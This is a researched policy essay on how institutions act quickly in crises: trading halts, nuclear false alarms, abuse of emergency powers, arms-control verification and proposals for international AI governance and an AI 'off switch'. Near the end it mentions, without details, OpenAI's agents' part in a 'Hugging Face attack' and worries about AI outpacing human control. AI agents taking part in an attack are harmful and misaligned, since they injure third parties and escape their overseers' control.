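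p × L > C + (1 − p) × R, which means p > (C + R) / (L + R)

If the response can do as much harm as the threat, R is also $10 trillion, and the threshold rises from 0.1 per cent to just over 50 per cent. A country that answers a missile warning by launching its own missiles is in an even worse position, because the launch would probably save few of the people under attack.

Officials can act on weak evidence when a step would do little harm and can be reversed. Otherwise, they should demand strong evidence. Weak evidence would more easily justify using the proposed powers to halt AI training if each halt were short.

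### Trading halts

Stock markets are a useful test of fast action because prices can collapse in minutes and regulators get another chance afterwards. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes the SEC's investigation of one such collapse. On the morning of 6 May 2010, there were orders to buy about 100,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. At 2.32 p.m., with US share prices already falling, a large trader started a computer program to sell 75,000 contracts. By about 2.45, buy orders for only about 1,000 contracts were left, and the price had dropped 5 per cent in five minutes.

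The SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60 per cent away from the securities' value moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The main indices recovered to end the day down about 3 per cent.

The market-wide halt was not triggered because it required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which dropped about 9 per cent. Under the rules at the time, a 10 per cent fall could not have stopped trading after 2.30 p.m. anyway. But the exchange where E-mini contracts trade had an automatic safeguard, which paused them for five seconds at 28 seconds after 2.45 p.m. Selling pressure then eased and buyers returned, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. The timing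 is consistent with that, but this was a single event, and CME Group had an interest in showing that its safeguard worked.

Individual shares kept crashing after the pause. Many trading firms had pauses of their own, and Berman found that they stopped trading at different times because they did not trust the prices. This was a sensible way for each firm to protect itself, but together the firms left the market without buyers. When Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23 per cent, nobody would put up the roughly $25 million needed to stop the fall, and the loss reached 36 per cent.

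Regulators therefore coordinated the pauses. In June 2010, the SEC approved a rule under which every US exchange would stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes (CNN Money, 2010). Limits on how far a share's price can move have since replaced this rule. In 2012, the exchanges also agreed on lower triggers for halting the whole market.

China introduced its own market-wide halt in January 2016, with triggers much closer together. The exchanges would stop trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent.

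| Market-wide rule | Falls that stop trading | First halt lasts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1988 | 250 and 400 points (then 12% and 19%) | 1 hour | Never |
| US, January 1997 | 350 and 550 points (about 5% and 8%) | 30 minutes | Both triggers on one day, October 1997 |
| US, April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | Up to 1 hour | Never |
| US, 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes | Four days in March 2020 |
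| China, January 2016 | 5% and 7% | 15 minutes | Two of its four days in force |

The Chinese rule closed the market early on its first day in use, 4 January. On 7 January the market traded for only 14 minutes, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). DW reported that prices hit the 7 per cent limit one minute after the 15-minute halt ended. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), its spokesman said the halts were not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. A ban on share sales by major shareholders was also about to expire, which gave investors another reason to sell.

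*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how a trading halt could hasten the selling it is meant to prevent. Investors cannot sell during a halt, so as prices approach the level that triggers one, some sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares. Their selling pushes prices closer to the trigger, which leads others to sell too. Traders call this the magnet effect.

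Chen and colleagues modelled how a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices fall by a set amount, affects the market before it is triggered. They then examined trading in E-mini stock-index futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market neared a trigger, prices swung more widely, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased, as the model predicted. But prices also swing more in any steep fall, and nobody can observe the same fall without the circuit breaker, so it is hard to tell how much of this the rule caused.

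The Working Group reached the opposite conclusion from the four halts of March 2020. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell by as much as 6.07 per cent but turned back before reaching the 7 per cent trigger. On the days it did reach that trigger, it fell further after trading resumed but never reached the second trigger at 13 per cent. The Working Group saw no sign of a magnet effect at either level. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, also found that traders held back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. However, exchanges had a stake in both studies, and four halts are a small sample.

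Research on China's market-wide trading halts is less favourable. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts made the market slower to find a price and more volatile. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares approaching their own daily price limits. The pull towards those limits was up to six times as strong when the whole market was within 3 percentage points of a halt.

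The triggers probably explain much of the difference between the two countries. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that China's rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the summer of 2015. The S&P 500 had fallen 7 per cent within a day only 16 times since 1962. Chinese investors therefore had good reason to expect a halt whenever prices dropped, and once the first halt ended, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would stop trading for the rest of the day.

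Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, recommends looking for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly rather than relying on price alone (Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Chen saw no obvious signs of disorder in March 2020 and thinks the US market would probably have been fine without the halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a trigger based on how widely prices are swinging, which reduces the harmful side effects in its model.

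People who see a restriction coming may try to escape it before it takes effect. On 7 March 2020, after Italian media published a draft order closing off Lombardy because of COVID-19, people rushed to catch night trains to the south. Health officials who publish a threshold for closing a city may therefore cause some of the travel they want to prevent.

### Nuclear false alarms

A false alarm in a stock market costs investors some money, but a false alarm about a nuclear attack could start a war. A US president might have less than 10 minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack.

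| Date | What the warning system showed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A missile from a submarine | A radar in Oregon misidentified an object in space |
| 9 November 1979 | 1,400 Soviet missiles | A test scenario in the US warning computer |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, at one US command | A worn-out computer chip |
| 26 September 1983 | 5 US missiles, on Soviet screens | Sunlight reflected from clouds |

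The false alarm of November 1979 was especially convincing. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the warning had the pattern of an all-out attack and appeared in more than one place, so it did not look like a local fault. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an attack was under way. By then, much of the available time had passed. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert and that an emergency command plane took off.

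Officers resolved the alarm by checking the satellites and radars directly, which showed no missiles. The other command centres could not independently confirm the alarm because they received their data from the same computer. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Independent sensors would have protected much better against false alarms. If each of two sensors gave a false alarm one day in a thousand, and their faults were unrelated, both would do so on the same day only about once in a million days.

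In June 1980 the officers could see that the sources disagreed. Within two minutes of the first warning, Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. No other command centre showed any missiles, according to a Pentagon memo published by the National Security Archive. The crews then shut down their engines but stayed in the aircraft. The crew of the president's emergency command plane had also begun automatic preparations for take-off. By the time the plane had taxied into position, the threat had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer there told the crew to wait. The equivalent plane in the Pacific did take off (National Security Archive).

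The military had thus pre-authorised the steps it could reverse, such as starting engines, while only the president could order a nuclear strike. That arrangement works only if the president receives good information. On one of these nights, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, while Kimball places it in June 1980.

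Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the automated parts of the warning system would probably produce misleading warnings from time to time. Time reports that Brown also saw no chance that anyone would take an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data. Under new procedures in June 1980, commanders had to confirm a warning before moving their forces (National Security Archive). This made accidental escalation less likely, but in a real attack the bombers would take off later and more of them might be destroyed on the ground.

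Regular practice may have helped the duty officers. A declassified document from the National Security Archive refers to 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, which officers at the command centres usually discussed and quickly dismissed. They therefore knew what a harmless launch looked like and whom to call about a doubtful one.

In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to interpret a warning with less help. A new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a war with only five missiles, and the ground radars had detected nothing. But missiles would have taken several more minutes to come within the radars' range, so the lack of radar detections was not yet strong evidence. Petrov later admitted he had not been certain.

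Petrov's case is a good argument for leaving room for human judgement, though another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine, in which case his superiors might still have waited for the radars to confirm it. We know about these alarms partly because they ended well, so we cannot use them to estimate how often people would make the right decision. They do show that, in a system with frequent false warnings, a few minutes spent on an independent check can be worth more than a faster response.

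### When governments abuse emergency powers

Emergency powers also let a government act quickly. They typically allow it to bypass parliament and suspend certain rights, and nine out of ten national constitutions contain them. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) counts 99 countries that were under a constitutional state of emergency in early May 2020.

Some leaders have used emergency powers for other purposes. When a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic soon after Rafael Trujillo took power in 1930, he used it to justify seizing bank accounts and imposing martial law. He ruled for three decades. After a failed coup in Turkey in 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency, detained thousands of people without trial and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees.

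As a first step towards finding out how common such effects are, Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018) measures the emergency powers that constitutions offer, combining six elements into an index from 0 to 1. Three cover how easy it is to declare an emergency: who may do so, who has to agree and on what grounds. The other three cover the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press.

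They then compared the index with deaths from natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. After allowing for the number of people affected, national income, population and type of government, they found more deaths where the constitution offered the government more emergency powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this result. How easy it was to declare an emergency made no consistent difference.

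Bjørnskov and Voigt think that extensive emergency powers cause deaths because governments misuse them. They may be right, but the result did not depend on whether a government had declared an emergency, and it is hard to see how unused powers would cause deaths. Unaccountable governments may be more likely both to write constitutions that grant these powers and to enforce building codes badly. The study is therefore better evidence that extensive powers fail to save lives than that they cause deaths.

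*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020) studied terrorism in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that governments became substantially more repressive after declaring an emergency. Countries already under a state of emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks, though this may be because governments keep emergencies in force where they expect more violence. Across emergencies of all kinds, conditions took longer to return to normal where governments had more power to gain.

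Cremer and Kemp point out that responses to existential risk carry risks of their own, and that the prospect of human extinction could justify almost any measure. They call a government's habit of reasserting its authority in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex". Their examples include the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance and detention in the United States 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the decision to let the US president alone order a nuclear attack.

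Their warning is persuasive, but they overstate part of the evidence. They cite the natural disaster study as showing that more people die when governments use more emergency provisions, but the study measured the powers written into constitutions. They also focus on abuses, although many governments gave up their COVID-19 powers when the pandemic eased. Their nuclear example is stronger, because a president who can rely on the submarines has time to consult others.

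Cremer and Kemp want decisions about extreme risks to be more democratic. Parliaments and the public cannot deliberate in the ten minutes after a warning, but they can debate in advance what should trigger a response, what officials may do and for how long.

### Limiting the damage

A narrow trigger leaves less room for abuse because it permits particular actions under conditions that others can check. A rule that lets health officers close an airport for three days after laboratories confirm a certain pathogen is much harder to misuse than a general power to do whatever an emergency requires. But such a rule may not cover the emergency that actually happens. The precise conditions in the World Bank's pandemic insurance kept money from Congo while people were dying there. Institutions therefore also need some discretion, preferably limited to reversible steps.

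When a measure expires automatically, the people who want to keep it have to defend it. WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months, and a US market-wide trading halt triggered by a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 ends after 15 minutes. But governments find it easier to renew their own powers. Congress set several surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then extended them repeatedly. American presidents renewed a national emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, every year for more than four decades.

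South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to renew after the first extension. An emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members and later ones need 60 per cent, so a governing party with a narrow majority cannot keep extending an emergency on its own.

Reviews after an emergency can correct a bad rule if someone kept good records. The SEC needed about three months to assemble the share-trading data for 6 May 2010 because each exchange stored its data differently. Reviewers should also be independent of the people who used the emergency power. The exchanges that judged the March 2020 trading halts a success had run those halts. A review comes too late if the action was irreversible, so reviews suit trading halts much better than missile launches.

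Separating the body that declares an emergency from the one that uses the powers removes the temptation to declare an emergency to gain power. In the Roman Republic, the Senate could call for a dictator, a consul named one, and the dictator normally served for no more than six months. Separation can make declaring an emergency harder, but Bjørnskov and Voigt's disaster study found no general sign that more people died where it was harder. That finding may not apply to faster catastrophes, because natural disasters usually leave a government days to obtain consent, and political parties rarely disagree about whether one has happened.

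When there are only minutes, one body can act first and another can decide whether the action may continue. Under the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, a president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations over Libya beyond 60 days, arguing that they were not "hostilities". A stricter rule would need to define the action precisely and let a court or another independent body enforce the deadline.

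Such rules can fail. *Is Constitutionalized Media Freedom only Window Dressing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that neither constitutional protection of the press nor guarantees of judicial independence reduced restrictions on the press after terrorist attacks. *Much Ado about Nothing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2025) similarly found that governments responded to the attacks themselves, whatever the constitution or counterterrorism laws provided. Physical or technical limits, such as a trading system that reopens by itself or a launch procedure that requires two people to turn separate keys, may hold better in a crisis than legal ones.

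## What can international bodies do?

A government's own courts can at least try to stop it from abusing emergency powers, but usually no court or police force can make it comply with a treaty. International bodies therefore depend on their members to accept rules and to punish whoever breaks them. They have four main functions: agreeing on the facts, setting rules, verification (checking by inspection or technical means that states keep an agreement) and coordinating the response to an emergency.

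### Agreeing what the facts are

Experts can agree on facts within days if they have settled beforehand how to measure them. The asteroid network issued its warning about 2024 YR4 two days after all three orbit centres put the chance of impact above 1 per cent.

An international scientific assessment takes far longer when the science is broad and governments have to approve the result. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a full assessment every five to seven years. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, note that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote a recent one, drawing on 14,000 papers. Government delegates go through the summaries line by line. A government that has approved a finding can hardly dismiss it later, but it is not obliged to act on it.

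Governments sometimes cannot agree even to commission a study. In 2019 and 2024, Switzerland proposed that the UN Environment Assembly have experts study geoengineering, and withdrew the proposal both times. The United States and Saudi Arabia were among the opponents in 2019. In 2024, African countries and others preferred a commitment not to use solar geoengineering.

### How fast states make rules

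A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected radioactive dust on a worker's shoes. On 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. The convention requires a state to notify "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, any country that an accident might affect.

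The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. Thirty years later it is still not in force.

Much of the difference comes from the treaties' ratification rules. Any three states could bring the notification convention into force, whereas the test ban cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, all of which had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China and India.

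Governments also give up less by agreeing to report accidents, which may embarrass them, than by agreeing to stop nuclear tests, which limits their weapons. The negotiators of 1986 made the convention even easier to accept by leaving out inspections and making it voluntary to report accidents with nuclear weapons. They could start from guidelines on reporting accidents that the IAEA had published the year before, and Chernobyl made governments willing to turn that advice into law.

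| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | January 1967 | October 1967 | 5, including the US, Britain and the Soviet Union |
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | September 1986 | October 1986 | Any 3 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals | September 1987 | January 1989 | 11, covering two-thirds of world consumption |
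| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | Any 65 |
| Nuclear test ban | September 1996 | Not in force | 44 named states |

States sometimes agree to limit a danger before it causes a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had stationed one there. Only two countries could have done so, and neither yet had forces that depended on orbital weapons. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, while the cause was still in dispute. The protocol also restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

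The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) argues that there is much less room for restraint once companies have released an AI capability or nuclear planners have come to rely on it. It describes an April 2026 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of gene splicing in 1975. The organisers wanted to find out whether AI laboratories, governments and weapons experts could work out limits before the law catches up.

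Governments that want rules before a disaster would therefore do well to draft the text early, let a few important states bring it into force, and begin with undemanding duties such as notification, though a treaty with three members binds only those three states. Letting members update the details without ratifying them again also saves time. Under the Montreal Protocol, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members. This would suit AI, because any definition of a dangerous system is likely to go out of date within a year or two. By contrast, no state can sign the Pandemic Agreement until all of them have agreed on an annex.

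### What nuclear inspectors can find

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. In checks called safeguards, inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, and leave cameras and seals behind.

The IAEA plans its safeguards around how quickly a state could make a bomb. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and estimates that a state could turn separated plutonium oxide into bomb parts in one to three weeks. It aims to detect the loss of such material within a month. For plutonium still in spent fuel, which must first be extracted, the goal is three months. A state that moved quickly could therefore finish the parts for a first bomb before inspectors noticed, though it would still be far from having an arsenal.

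Inspectors cannot find an undeclared nuclear programme by counting declared material. Iraq hid one until after the Gulf War of 1991, although inspectors regularly visited some of the sites it used. In 1997 the IAEA approved an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it.

In 1992, samples taken by IAEA inspectors suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council the following year. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after the inspectors' discovery.

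A little arithmetic shows why detection is not enough. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats unnoticed, and loses P if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability q. Cheating is a bad bet when

q × P > (1 − q) × G, which means q > G / (G + P)

Inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheats if the penalty equals the gain from cheating, but only a little over one in ten if the penalty is nine times the gain. If other states won't impose any penalty, even certain detection gives a state no reason to comply. North Korea suffered sanctions but kept the bomb, so detection did not take away what it had gained.

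An international body can do some monitoring before its treaty takes effect. The organisation for the nuclear test ban treaty already runs some 300 stations that record vibrations, sound waves and radioactive particles, and they detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

### Chemical and biological weapons

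The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) reported that it had around 500 staff and an annual budget of about €70 million. Its inspectors checked the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which members completed in July 2023.

On paper the OPCW can also act fast. Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The suspected state can negotiate over what inspectors see, but must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. No member is known to have used this power. A government that did so would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing,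 and the accused might demand an inspection in return.

Establishing who is to blame has been much slower. Inspectors reached the Syrian town of Douma two weeks after an attack in April 2018 killed dozens of people. They reported in March 2019 that the weapon had probably been chlorine, and in January 2023 that the Syrian air force had probably dropped it. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 over earlier attacks. Stronger penalties would have needed approval from the Security Council, where Russia repeatedly used its veto to protect Syria.

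The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. According to Rhodes and Kemp, three people staffed its support unit. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built up a huge weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role only in 1992.

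Verification is harder for biological weapons than for nuclear weapons. A factory can use the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons, and a few bacteria can be grown into a large stock, so measuring how much a country holds proves very little. Negotiators spent years designing an inspection system until the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

Members tried again in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its December 2025 session ended without an agreed final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By the summer of 2026 the group had spent 50 working days on substance, according to Richard Guthrie's meeting reports for CBW Events (2026). By late August delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft text, at least informally. The final five days of talks are scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the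 United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*. A conference of all members is due to consider the outcome in 2027.

The draft would create two new mechanisms, one to review advances in science and one to help members cooperate. It sets out only what later discussions of verification might cover, so even a success in December would not bring inspectors soon. Failure could do serious harm. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warns that the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie has heard some delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better, and considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice.

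### The emergency platform that never opened

UN agencies can coordinate the response to an emergency quickly when it is clearly one agency's responsibility, as a reactor accident is the IAEA's. They do worse when a crisis spreads across several fields. On 23 March 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries could fight COVID-19. The Security Council supported the call only on 1 July, after the United States and China quarrelled for months over whether the text should mention WHO.

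In 2021 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" for what he called complex global shocks, meaning sudden crises too broad for any country or agency to handle alone. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* describes it as a way to bring the necessary people together automatically. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) defines it as a set of protocols, with no permanent staff or building. The Secretary-General would activate it for a limited period after consulting governments. Possible triggers included the release of a dangerous pathogen, a major disruption of the internet and an event in outer space.

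Shortly before world leaders met to vote, the Stimson Center (2024) found that the plan's backers still had to settle who could trigger the platform, where its resources would come from and how to win over doubtful governments. The leaders adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024. In its paragraph on global shocks, they agreed only to "consider approaches" to a stronger UN response, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states. The paragraph does not name a platform.

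According to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, officials then formed an internal task team by April 2025, wrote a short paper mapping existing arrangements by June, and planned to consult governments in the last quarter of the year. There is no public sign that a platform followed. Ministers took stock of the Pact in July 2026 and, IISD (2026) reports, looked to a 2028 review as the chance to turn its promises into measurable results.

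Governments had some reason to be wary, because a Secretary-General who can declare a global emergency gains influence that nobody voted on. But the platform could only have been used to call people to a meeting. Calling a meeting takes few resources and is easy to reverse, so it is a good candidate for pre-authorised action.

### Where the law has gaps

In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp examined the treaties and organisations that deal with each major hazard. They defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill a tenth of humanity. They found no central body with the power to foresee such risks or coordinate the response to them. The UN's disaster-reduction office deals mainly with natural hazards on a smaller scale.

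Researchers have found that there are many international rules on nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, but that the means of enforcing them are usually weak. The climate treaties are designed for a gradual rise in average temperature, and none provides for a rapid response if an ice sheet or a forest seems about to pass a tipping point.

No international law dealt specifically with solar geoengineering. A 1976 convention bans modifying the environment as a weapon, but its preamble welcomes peaceful uses. In 2010 the members of the biodiversity convention decided against large-scale geoengineering until there was enough science to justify it. That decision isn't binding, and the United States, one of the countries most able to deploy the technology, doesn't belong to the convention. No international law directly governed highly capable AI either.

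The amount of international law on a risk bears little relation to the size of the danger. Rhodes and Kemp put the frequency of super-eruptions, the largest volcanic eruptions, at about one every 17,000 years. Globally catastrophic asteroid impacts happen only once in several hundred thousand years. Yet volcanologists have no international organisation in charge and no standard alert levels, and one worldwide database lets researchers withhold new data for two years. Having many treaties does not guarantee protection either. There are about 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements, but no overarching one on fresh water or nitrogen pollution.

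The survey is better at identifying missing rules than at showing which gaps are dangerous. Asteroid warning works well with hardly any binding law, because no country gains by hiding an asteroid's orbit. Legal gaps matter much more for geoengineering and AI, where a country may benefit from going ahead while others hold back. The survey is also out of date on AI.

### What exists for AI

In September 2026 UN Secretary-General Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). The bodies the UN has created to deal with runaway AI can study and discuss it, but cannot make rules or inspect anything.

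In the 2024 Pact for the Future, world leaders promised a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI. Diplomats were still working on a first draft when they met to discuss the Pact's progress in March 2025, a meeting covered in Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025). The General Assembly set up both the panel and the dialogue that August. It appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, over the objection of the United States, and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July. The appointments came about 17 months after the promise, which is quick for the UN but slow by the standards of AI. The panel reports once a year.

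Several governments have also set up institutes that test advanced AI models. Nine countries and the European Union linked these institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a member. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint tests, and they can start this work within weeks because it needs no treaty. But the network has no power to make a company hand over a model or to block a model's release.

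### Four designs for AI institutions

Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, set out four possible international institutions in 2023.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Existing example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and benefits | IPCC | Thin research and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps check compliance | IAEA, or the UN's civil aviation agency | Slow standards and reluctant states |
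| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | Spreading dangerous capabilities |
| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers and computing power for safety work | CERN | Access to companies' models |

The UN panel now does part of the commission's job. Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission representing every region could reach agreement in time, and thought smaller, less formal panels might have to fill in.

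The governance organisation would matter most for a fast-moving danger, and nothing like it exists. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, let the organisation audit their regulators or, most intrusively, let inspectors visit large data centres. To persuade states to join, members could refuse AI products from countries without a certificate, much as they can refuse flights from countries that fail aviation standards. Ho and colleagues concede that international standard-setting is slow, and suggest that a small group of leading states deal with urgent risks first.

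Inspectors could find the largest AI projects because training an advanced model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, but this may become harder as training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in four years, and far more groups could afford to run one in secret. An international body would then have to keep lowering its threshold for monitoring, which would increasingly burden ordinary users of computing, or accept that it controls only the newest models.

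In 2025, Barnett and Scher proposed that states take the more drastic step of building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They expect that states will eventually need to use it. They compare this with three alternatives: a US government project that races to dominate AI, light regulation much like today's, and a stand-off in which countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage. They judge that all three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The stand-off, for instance, would be stable only while rivals could monitor and sabotage each other's projects.

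These ratings are their own opinions, and they admit that a halt would be hard to achieve and is not a complete strategy. But the case for being able to stop does not depend on their forecast. A government that thinks it probably won't need a halt might still want the option, just as it buys fire engines without expecting a fire on any particular day.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Many employees of the leading AI companies expressed a similar view in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter they published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when the blogger Willison wrote about it shortly afterwards.

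The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

They turned to a government because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that experts see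 a need for neutral, government-backed rules and a way to verify that every company is slowing down.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's AI company seems to have signed. The letter is therefore strong evidence that influential people in the industry want the option to slow down, though it is weak evidence about what most employees think.

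Some signatories disagreed about what should follow. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, pointed out that companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, which is a further reason to involve governments. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher also work, complained that the letter played down the danger of extinction and argued that security measures would be useless against machines that rapidly improve themselves.

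The letter doesn't specify who would decide that AI is moving too fast, how they would measure it or what would happen to a country that refused to slow down. It was probably vague on purpose, since a detailed plan would have attracted fewer signatures. But governments already had an agency and a set of guidelines when the 1986 disaster happened, and they had neither for slowing down AI after the Hugging Face attack.

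### One central body or several?

Rhodes and Kemp treat the lack of a central body as a serious gap. Such a body could notice dangers that fall between existing organisations, such as an AI system that helps someone design a pathogen. It would also prevent governments from choosing the organisation with the weakest rules. Small countries, which cannot send diplomats to dozens of separate meetings, could take part more easily.

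A body that covers every hazard needs nearly everyone's consent, and one determined member can hold it up, as happens in the Security Council. It is also exposed to common-cause failure, because protection against every hazard suffers at once if a large donor leaves or a member blocks the budget. When the United States, long WHO's biggest funder, left in January 2026, countries could still watch for asteroids and tsunamis because other bodies do that work.

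Several overlapping bodies can also move at different speeds. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has about 40 members, but many other states adopt its standards because they consider it in their interest. A few leading AI countries could start the same way. Ho and colleagues warn that countries left out at first may be harder to recruit later, particularly if they suspect the founders wrote the rules to benefit themselves.

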